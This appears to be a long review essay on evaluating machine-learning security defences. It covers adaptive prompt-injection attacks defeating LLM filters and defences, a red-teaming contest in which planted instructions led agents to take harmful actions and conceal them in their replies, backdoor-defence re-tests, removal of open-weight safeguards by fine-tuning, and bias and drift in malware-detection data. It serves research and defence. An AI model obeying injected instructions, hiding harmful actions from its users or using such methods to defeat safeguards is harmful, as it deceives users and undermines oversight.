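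Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. Adaptive attacks got past Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. The last kind of defence relies on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about. One example, MELON, failed in 76% of cases even when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Attackers could make a model protected by the other, Data Sentinel, do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy.

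Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures may not be comparable across defences, because they tested each one roughly as its designers had. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers concerns harmful text, while the 96% for Meta-SecAlign concerns actions in a simulated office. However, they ran several of the defences on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios with the same underlying models. In the table, "fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack template, and "adaptive" is the share of scenarios in which an automated search found a working attack within 800 queries.

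| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (some scenarios excluded) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
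| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini with no added defence already stops the standard template every time, so a 0% attack success rate after adding a defence is no evidence that the defence works. The adaptive search still broke the bare model in three quarters of the scenarios.

PIGuard looks like the best of the filters, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large difference even with only 80 scenarios. The difference may be luck, since they report that the search varies a lot from run to run, or Spotlighting may help some models a little.

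They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The human success rate is mostly due to the number of people trying. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also ran only once per scenario and would probably have done better with several runs.

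Whether all twelve results count as breaks depends on what the designers had claimed. The attacker saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which few real attackers would. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which re-tested other published safeguards, says its results come from a harder test than the original ones and are "not a correction of the original papers". That description is fair to designers who made narrow claims. But a prompt injection defence that works only when the attacker doesn't adapt is useful mainly against careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues credit the filters with roughly that much usefulness.

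Other teams have found the same pattern. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, used coding assistants to attack the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Zloczower and three co-authors (2026) surveyed 15 defences meant to stop people from removing a model's safeguards by further training. Designers had mostly tested these against fixed attacks too. The survey found that all 15 share the weakness of obscuring the path to the harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. Obfuscated gradients did something similar for image classifiers.

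### How much of the known range of attacks the benchmarks cover

A test set can be narrow as well as old. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues tried to measure how narrow such test sets are. They took 932 papers on attacks against language models from a public database and had a language model extract every attack that works through a deployed model's inputs. Merging duplicates, including 29 different names for GCG, left 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 types, 106 of which they had added because the attacks seemed possible, though no paper in the collection mentioned them.

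They then drew a grid with four rows for the attacker's goals and six columns for the layers of protection that an attack bypasses. The rows are harmful output, control of the system's actions, theft of information, and disruption of the service. Finally, they read the documentation of six public benchmarks and marked the cells that each one tests.

HarmBench tests four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, both test the same two other cells. The remaining three benchmarks cover no further cells, so the six together cover at most 25% of the grid. None of them tests service disruption, although one published attack makes a model produce 46 times as many tokens as it should, which the operator pays for.

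The 25% depends heavily on how the researchers drew the grid. If attack types are counted instead of cells, coverage is about 80%, because the benchmarks test the cells that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues reject the 80% figure because they say it confuses research attention with danger. That is a good argument, but counting every cell equally is also arbitrary, and one of the six covered cells contains no attack types from their own taxonomy. Both figures are also generous, because a cell counts as covered if a benchmark tests anything in it. HarmBench, for example, has 18 attack methods, while the four cells it covers contain 364 attack types.

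The sorting seems reliable enough for this purpose. People who checked 200 of the model's classifications agreed with 92% of them, and a second model chose the same cell 80.5% of the time. The reliability of the collection of papers is less certain, because the database doesn't publish its inclusion criteria. Neither classification errors nor the selection of papers affects the finding about service disruption, which comes from the benchmarks' documentation.

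In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI agents in September 2026. Of 66 studies, 22 carried out a concrete attack on an agent and released at least some code, prompts or data. Sixteen of these tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 evaluated a defence. Ten of the 11 benchmarks they also examined test only single agents.

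The number of defence evaluations is low partly because a study had to contain an attack to be included. Baek and colleagues say their findings describe these studies and not the whole field. They add that the seven evaluations differ in ways a count can't show, including whether the attacker adapted to the defence.

Baek and colleagues found that benchmarks differ in what they count as a successful attack. Success can mean that the model wrote forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information, finished a harmful task or changed something outside the system. They propose reporting three levels separately: the model's response changed, the agent's plan or action changed, or the attack caused verifiable harm. A defence could fail often at the first level and rarely at the third, and a single attack success rate would hide this.

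### Contests that collect new attacks

Public contests are one way to get new attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran one in late 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute and several leading developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. For three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. To win, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final reply from revealing this. A program checked the actions in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged the reply.

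Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, contributed to the method of analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model, and that security evaluations have to keep changing because attackers keep changing their methods.

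These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues mainly because Gray Swan divided successes by all attempts, including the clumsy ones. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any of 800 queries from their automated search worked. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The share of scenarios broken is the more relevant figure unless an attacker can try only once. For every model, successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

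After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A static test set collected from weak models can therefore give a strong model a perfect score without testing it.

The public part of the contest data has this problem by design. To avoid handing out working attacks, the organisers published only 95, all against Qwen, and chose ones that had failed on every closed model. They gave the full set to CAISI and the UK institute. That was probably the responsible choice, but it means the public attacks should have a success rate close to 0% against any closed model from the contest.

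The contest made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in real life, and harder in others. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked developers to switch off their additional filters. But each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would usually know less. However, like any measured success rate, they are a lower bound for the strongest attacker the rules allow. The organisers also ran each attempt only once, and repeating a successful attack on the same model often failed.

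Gray Swan has continued the contest with new scenarios and newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026. Changing the scenarios and models keeps the attacks up to date, but scores from different rounds are hard to compare.

### Defences tested adaptively from the start

Some designers of the broken defences have accepted the result and tried again. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign came largely from Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and their colleagues at Berkeley. Wagner had co-written the 2016 attack on defensive distillation, and Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's designers, helped break StruQ in 2025. In *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the group states that Meta-SecAlign reported single-digit attack success rates against static attacks, but that the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time.

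They give two reasons. First, they had trained Meta-SecAlign only on weak, ready-made attacks. Second, the training objective rewarded safe replies but also penalised the model for drifting too far from the original, undefended model. The original model behaves badly on an input containing an attack, so the penalty pulled the new model back towards bad behaviour. SecPO instead compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the same input without the attack. It also trains on strong attacks generated during training, much like the adversarial training that remained effective for images.

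Chen and colleagues then tested SecPO with Nasr and colleagues' attack. With up to 800 attempts per task, the attack succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

Results for a related defence from the same group show how little they could have learned from the static test. On AgentDojo's standard template, Peng and colleagues measured nearly equal attack success rates of 4.7% against their new method and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. Under an adaptive attack on a different benchmark, the rates were 9.0% and 94.0%, respectively.

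These results are much better, but the designers ran the tests themselves, as most designers of the thirteen image defences had done in 2020. Chen and colleagues' main tests also assume that the attacker can't see the model's weights, although they have released the weights, which lets outsiders check the results. They do report improved resistance to two attacks that use the weights.

Several other 2026 papers include adaptive attacks, but the effort put into those attacks varies widely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six, and the strongest succeeded 7.5% of the time on one model and 5.0% on another. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) gave the attacker three rounds of revision against its finished guard. The guard lowered the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%, but that of the hardest group of attacks only from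 53.3% to 43.3%. *PIPES* (2026) is generous in letting the attacker read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, but it allows at most ten attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the search needed a median of at least 13 queries for its first success against every combination of model and defence, including models with no defence. An attacker limited to ten attempts may therefore fail only because the test ended too early.

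There is no common standard yet for how hard an adaptive attacker should try, but *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) applies one rule to many defences for web-browsing agents. Its attacker knows how each defence works, but not the model's weights, and refines the attack separately for each defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found that most of the evidence on defences that restrict what an agent can do still came from static benchmarks, and that nobody had put together an independent adaptive test.

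## Datasets, models and attacks that defences were never tested on

The attackers described so far mostly used the same datasets as the defences' designers, which was the fair way to test the designers' claims. But a defence can also fail without a new attack when someone uses it on larger images, with more classes or on a different kind of network.

### How a defence comes to depend on its benchmark

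A few image datasets dominate this research. MNIST contains small grey pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K, with more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is much closer to what a deployed system might process, but it takes far more computing time.

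The number of classes in a dataset can affect whether a backdoor defence works. Some defences, such as Spectral Signatures, examine the training images of each class and remove the unusual ones. This is sensible for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the training data by adding a trigger to 500 images and relabelling them all as, say, "truck", the truck class then has about 5,500 images, 9% of them poisoned. CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of images over ten times as many classes, so the same 1% makes up half of the target class. In ImageNet-1K it makes up about 91%, so the genuine images are the unusual ones.

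Other defences become too slow. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, searches for a possible trigger for every class in turn, so it runs ten searches on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-1K.

A defence can also depend on the type of network. Most image defences were developed for convolutional networks, such as ResNet, which slide small filters across the picture. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. A defence that looks for filters responding only to the trigger has to be redesigned for a transformer.

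Nearly every defence has a few numerical settings that someone has to choose, such as how unusual an image must be before the defence removes it. If designers choose them on the same benchmark that they report, the score will be too high. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true score of 50%, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points. The best of the 20 will typically score nearly 54%. The same bias can affect a whole field even if nobody tunes any settings. If researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that do well on CIFAR-10, the published defences will suit CIFAR-10 better than they suit other datasets.

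A successful test on CIFAR-10 shows only that a defence worked on tiny photographs in ten classes, with the settings, type of network and attacks used in the test. That is some reason to try the defence on similar tasks, but little reason to rely on it for medical scans or malware. For malware, results also depend on how people collected the samples and how old the samples are.

### What researchers tested in 183 papers

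Abad and colleagues measured how common these habits are in 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025 and nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. They recorded how the designers had tested each defence.

Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. In its conclusion, the survey reports that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is probably a mistake, because the survey also reports that most designers used three datasets, which would be impossible if 73% had used at most two. The first figure still means that the typical defence was tested on small images in a few classes and never on a large, varied dataset.

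Designers typically tested their defences on one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet, and against one to five attacks. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. The two most common are BadNets, which puts a small patch on the picture, and Blended, which lays a faint second image over it. Both change the labels of the poisoned pictures, so a person checking the training data could notice a picture of a cat labelled "truck". Few designers tested against clean-label attacks, which are much harder to spot because the attacker leaves the labels correct.

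About 58% of the defences came with a test against an adaptive attacker (roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). By contrast, nearly all defences against adversarial examples came with such a test by early 2020.

Measurements were often missing too. Running time was reported for only about 5% of all the defences. The more serious gap is in clean accuracy, which was reported for only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences.

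### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran some of the defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet (which warps the picture very slightly), AdvDoor (which adds a faint computed pattern) and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The attacker poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and some runs had no attack. Not counting those of two detectors, 2,798 runs finished, and they took more than 170 days of computing time.

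Abad and colleagues give the number of defences as 15 in some places and 16 in others. The correct number is 16, because one of the 15 rows in their list contains two defences, I-BAU and BAN. They ran the main experiments on 13 of the defences and a smaller, separate test on the other three, which detect whether a model contains a backdoor.

Several defences did very well on MNIST. PDB, for example, kept clean accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. The next table shows how seven of the defences performed on the two harder datasets when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, averaged over networks and attacks. With no defence, the attacks that worked on each dataset succeeded about 75% of the time on average over all poisoning rates. Clean accuracy without an attack averaged about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

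| Defence | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
| BadExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |
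| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU destroys the model, leaving it with a clean accuracy of 1.7%. A paper that reported only the attack success rate of 4.4% would make the defence look excellent. NAD's clean accuracy is 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Its attack success rate was 50% even when nobody had poisoned the data, so that rate can't reflect a backdoor. Probably about half of the ruined models gave the attacker's chosen label to every picture.

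Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data before training, was the only method that combined low attack success with high accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Its accuracy ranged from roughly 66% to 80% depending on the network, almost as high as that of the undefended models, and the attack success rate was at most about 1%. This result is impressive, but it covers only three of the five attacks, because AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly ever worked on ImageNet-1K even with no defence. None of the five was designed to defeat Metasift.

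Metasift also did badly on CIFAR-100, with about 12% accuracy and an attack success rate that rose to 68% when the attacker poisoned 20% of the data. A defence that copes with a hard dataset can therefore fail on an easier one, and the same is true of attacks. Incompatibility Clustering, a defence published in 2023, let BadNets succeed 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100, although BadNets is about the oldest and simplest backdoor attack.

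The type of network also made a large difference. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defences kept accuracy high on all the convolutional networks but lowered it sharply on the transformer.

Narcissus was the hardest attack on CIFAR-100. PDB and NAD could cut the success rate of some simpler attacks to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. The defences that best stopped Narcissus, including Metasift, did so by cutting accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace was a compromise, with about 22% attack success and 53% accuracy. In the separate test of detectors, most successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks were caught, but Narcissus was missed. One detector, Unicorn, couldn't run on MNIST without modification because it requires colour images.

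To compare how stable the defences were, Abad and colleagues calculated how far each one's attack success rate (ASR) moved between datasets:

$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{d,e}^{D_i}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

Here $d$ is the defence, $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ is the number of datasets, and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the defence's average attack success rate over the datasets in experiment $e$. A lower score means the defence is more stable. If a defence lets through 5% of attacks on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K, the average is 40%, the distances from it are 35, 15 and 50 points, and the score is about 33.

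Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored close to zero, but a model that is equally useless everywhere gets a perfect score on this measure. The first two defences lost most or all of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB did not finish there within the ten-hour time limit.

In their re-test, Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they say probably made several defences look worse than they are. A competent engineer would adjust the settings for a new dataset, but many designers gave no method for choosing them, and an engineer who doesn't know whether the data contains a backdoor can't adjust them by watching the attack success rate. The re-test also leaves out CIFAR-10, the dataset most designers had used, so it doesn't measure how much worse each defence performs on other datasets. The 16 defences are not a random sample of the 183,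 because Abad and colleagues needed code that ran and favoured recent work. The results are good evidence that success on one dataset doesn't reliably carry over to another, but weaker evidence about the merits of any single defence.

### Too many datasets in research on tables

Research on tabular data has nearly the opposite problem, because its studies are spread across many datasets. Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, like loan applications or records of network traffic. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed new attacks on tabular models. The studies used 61 different datasets, of which 32 appear in only one study each (the review's own summary says 34) and just five appear in more than four. This makes it hard to tell whether a new attack is stronger than an old one or was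 tested on easier data.

Individual studies also used few datasets: 12 of the 53 used one and 22 used two. Some of the datasets are strange choices for security research, such as measurements of iris flowers from 1936 and data on the chemistry of wines. An attacker would have no reason to target an iris classifier. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that researchers use such data because the field has no standard benchmark.

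An attack study can prove with a single dataset that one fraud detector is vulnerable, but not that the attack works on tabular models in general. Of the 53 studies, 24 presented their method as general. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept a single dataset when the application is narrow, as in fraud detection, or when the researchers had to build the dataset at some expense.

### Two safeguards that failed after small changes

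Whether a defence works can depend on details much smaller than the choice of dataset. The clearest example comes from open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and further train them. A little further training is usually enough to remove a model's refusals. Zloczower and co-authors surveyed safeguards meant to prevent this.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two of these, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. TAR repeatedly simulates further training by an attacker and adjusts the model so that this training fails. Qi and colleagues began with the designers' code and released models, and used only the kinds of attack the designers had said their safeguards would resist.

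Qi and colleagues retested the RepNoise defence, changing only the order of the attacker's training data. RepNoise's designers had switched off random shuffling, so their test gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran each attack five times. The published score was within the range of their results, so it was reproducible in the narrow sense. But at two of the three settings in the main test, the worst of the five runs made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

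TAR had the same problem. Its designers measured an attack's success with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. They had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third recovered only part of the knowledge, scoring about 45%. When each attack was run five times, its best run scored above 60%, close to the original model's score. If an attack succeeds one time in five, a designer who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing the weakness, which falls to about 11% with ten runs.

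Changing the format of the questions, with no further training, also raised the score of TAR's first released version from about 25% to over 45%. The designers' second version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Further training on material that TAR's designers had not tried to remove brought back much of the hazardous knowledge, which suggests that the model had never lost it.

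According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's designers tested it against 28 attacks, far more than most teams attempt. However, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of training on the same dataset with different settings, and the remaining eight used three other datasets. The designers themselves reported that one variant largely broke TAR, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, and the main results were averages over all of them. Suppose 26 attacks leave the model at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 28%, which looks like success, but anyone who picks either of those two attacks gets 65%.

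A standard formula from statistics shows how little near-copies of a test add. If $n$ tests have the same variance and every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. Twenty tests with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Four tests with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.5, or twice as much for a fifth of the work. For security the case for variety is stronger still, because the average matters less than the worst result, and a twenty-first version of a familiar attack is unlikely to be the worst. This is also why Abad and colleagues recommend covering different kinds of dataset, network and attack instead of simply adding more of each.

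Qi and colleagues consulted the designers of both safeguards, and used TAR's second version for most tests at its designers' request. The closest thing to a public reply is the revised version of the TAR paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Qi and colleagues had quoted a claim of resistance to 5,000 steps of further training. In the revision, Tamirisa and colleagues claim "hundreds of steps" and count 26 attacks. They also concede that the method has "varying robustness" to some kinds of training and is sensitive to which attacks they simulated. They cite the re-test and thank five of its authors for discussions, so the criticism may well have influenced the wording.

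They still maintain that TAR is a large improvement. In their own tests on biology questions, the average score after an attack was 35.2% with TAR, compared with 61% to 66% with the four other methods they tested and 70.5% with no safeguard. TAR may be a large improvement against the average attack in their collection, but these averages don't measure how it performs against the worst one.

Newer safeguards of this type had also not been systematically tested against well-known attacks that involve no further training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that these attacks raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. For TAR at least, this kind of attack was outside the stated threat model, so a successful one would not count as a break. It would still matter to a developer deciding whether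 to publish a model's weights.

### When a small benchmark is good enough

The best argument for small benchmarks is that they need less computing power. The re-test by Abad and colleagues used up the full annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, including preparation and failed attempts. Some runs on ImageNet-1K needed over 300 gigabytes of memory, and several timed out after 10 or 24 hours. If conferences demanded results at this scale for every paper, they would shut out most university groups. A small first test also lets researchers discard bad ideas quickly.

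But a small-scale test can also lead researchers to discard good ideas. Anyone who had screened these defences on CIFAR-100 with default settings would have rejected Metasift, the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K. A poor result on a small dataset is a reason to check the settings before giving up on the method.

Small benchmarks also make results comparable, whereas research on tabular data is scattered because it lacks a common benchmark. But even two scores on the same dataset, such as CIFAR-10, may come from quite different tests. Abad and colleagues found that designers chose the share of poisoned data more or less arbitrarily and often didn't report how well the attack worked without the defence. They propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to include, which would make results comparable and save researchers from rerunning old defences. The list would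 need a maintainer, and researchers would have to agree to use it.

Of the 160 defences that Abad and colleagues sorted by type of data, designers had tested 140 on only one type, such as images or text. That isn't necessarily a fault, because Abad and colleagues note that in industry a defence built for one application is often more reliable than a general one.

Physical security has long used limited claims of this sort. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what the rating covers. A defence for a hospital's X-ray classifier could make an equally limited claim. Its designers could reasonably skip ImageNet-1K, and would do better to test the defence on X-rays from several hospitals and machines, on each type of network the hospital might use, and against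 attacks that work in different ways.

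## How the origin and date of security data change the result

The origin or date of the test data can make a defence's score misleading, even without a new attack. Much of the evidence comes from systems that use machine learning for security tasks, such as malware detectors.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data doesn't represent what the system will meet in use, affected at least part of the work in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, where designers train or tune a model with information they wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%.

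Two people reviewed each paper independently and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. Arp and colleagues picked the papers to cover many topics, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the whole field. Most authors who answered a survey, however, agreed that the mistakes are widespread. Readers can allow for a limitation they know about, but authors had discussed only 22% of the mistakes in their own papers.

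*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) similarly reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security, using a new list of nine mistakes. Every paper contained at least one, and the papers discussed 15.7% of the mistakes found in them.

### Malware from one market, harmless apps from another

Drebin is a well-known detector of malicious Android apps. It lists features of an app's code, such as the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains, and learns how strongly each one points to malware.

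Researchers often get their apps from AndroZoo, a public collection that covers many app markets. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A random sample of harmless apps and malware will therefore contain mostly harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese markets.

To test whether it matters where malicious apps come from, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps to each, taken from two Chinese markets for one dataset and from Google Play for the other. Then they trained and tested two detectors, Drebin and Opseqs, on each dataset. In the table, precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malware it detects.

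| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

Drebin missed about 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps in the first dataset and 154 in the second. Its accuracy hardly changed, because harmless apps outnumber malware ten to one. A program that labelled every app harmless would be 91% accurate.

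The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards calling an app harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. That may not explain the whole drop in recall. Malware on Google Play has already got past Google's own checks, so it may be harder to detect.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran a more direct test. They trained detectors on harmless apps from one source and malware from another, using Google Play and a group of smaller markets, and then swapped the two sources in the test data. Drebin's F1 score fell from 0.899 to 0.082, and four other detectors did about as badly. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that is low if either is low:

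$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because apps differ between markets. When Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless and malicious apps that all came from Google Play, it scored 0.776 on Google Play and 0.265 on the smaller markets. But a score of 0.082 is worse than flagging every app as malware, which would score 0.18 even if only one app in ten were malicious. The detectors were systematically wrong, as one would expect if they had mostly learned to tell the markets apart.

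### Drift and temporal snooping

Drift is change over time in the data that a deployed system receives. *DRMD* (2025) explains that harmless apps change as developers add features, and malware changes as its writers try to make it look harmless. New malware families (groups of closely related programs) also appear. A detector can therefore get worse even if nobody has studied it or designed an attack against it.

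Ten-fold cross-validation, a common way of testing classifiers, hides the effect of the data's date. Researchers shuffle the data, split it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Suppose a malware family first appears in June 2016. Shuffling puts some of its variants in the training data and others in the test data, so the detector recognises the test variants easily. A detector built in 2014 would have had no examples of the family. Training on data from after the test period is called temporal snooping, and it makes a detector appear able to recognise malware that did not yet exist.

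*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Under cross-validation, the F1 scores were 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's functions call one another. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores were 0.58 and 0.32. Cross-validation also gave them about twice as much training data, which may explain part of the gap.

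Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test. All the training data must be older than all the test data. Harmless apps and malware must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can separate them by the version of Android they were written for. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its real-world share, which they estimate at about 10% for Android.

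The third rule matters because precision depends on how rare malware is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 900 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 810 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. If only 100 are malicious, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, and its F1 score falls to 0.77. MaMaDroid reported its highest F1 score, 0.99, on data that was 86% malware.

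### A score that takes time into account

To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. They divide the test data into $N$ consecutive periods, such as months, and compute a score for each period, usually the F1 score. Call these scores $s_1$ to $s_N$. They then average each pair of neighbouring scores and take the mean of those averages:

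$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}+\frac{s_2+s_3}{2}+\dots+\frac{s_{N-1}+s_N}{2}\right)$$

If a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four periods, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.70. A detector that scored 0.7 in every period would also have an AUT of 0.70. Someone who plans to retrain after two periods should prefer the first detector, so the individual scores are worth checking too.

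The measure changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid was ahead on the best scores in the original papers, but over 24 months of realistic testing it had an AUT of 0.32, against 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Drebin did better than the neural network in the first few months, but its performance declined faster.

Following the three rules doesn't make results from different datasets comparable. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on two datasets that follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the years both cover, 2014 to 2018. The detectors did consistently better on APIGraph. Drebin's AUT, for example, averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

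The source of the apps probably explains some of this, since nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps were on Google Play and 82% of its malware came from a collection called VirusShare. The threshold for labelling an app as malware also differs. Researchers usually label apps with VirusTotal, which runs a file through many virus scanners. An app counts as malware in APIGraph if at least 15 scanners flagged it, but in Transcendent if at least four did. A high threshold leaves out the apps that scanners disagree about, which are likely to be hard to classify. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, the AUT of HCC, the strongest detector on that dataset, fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

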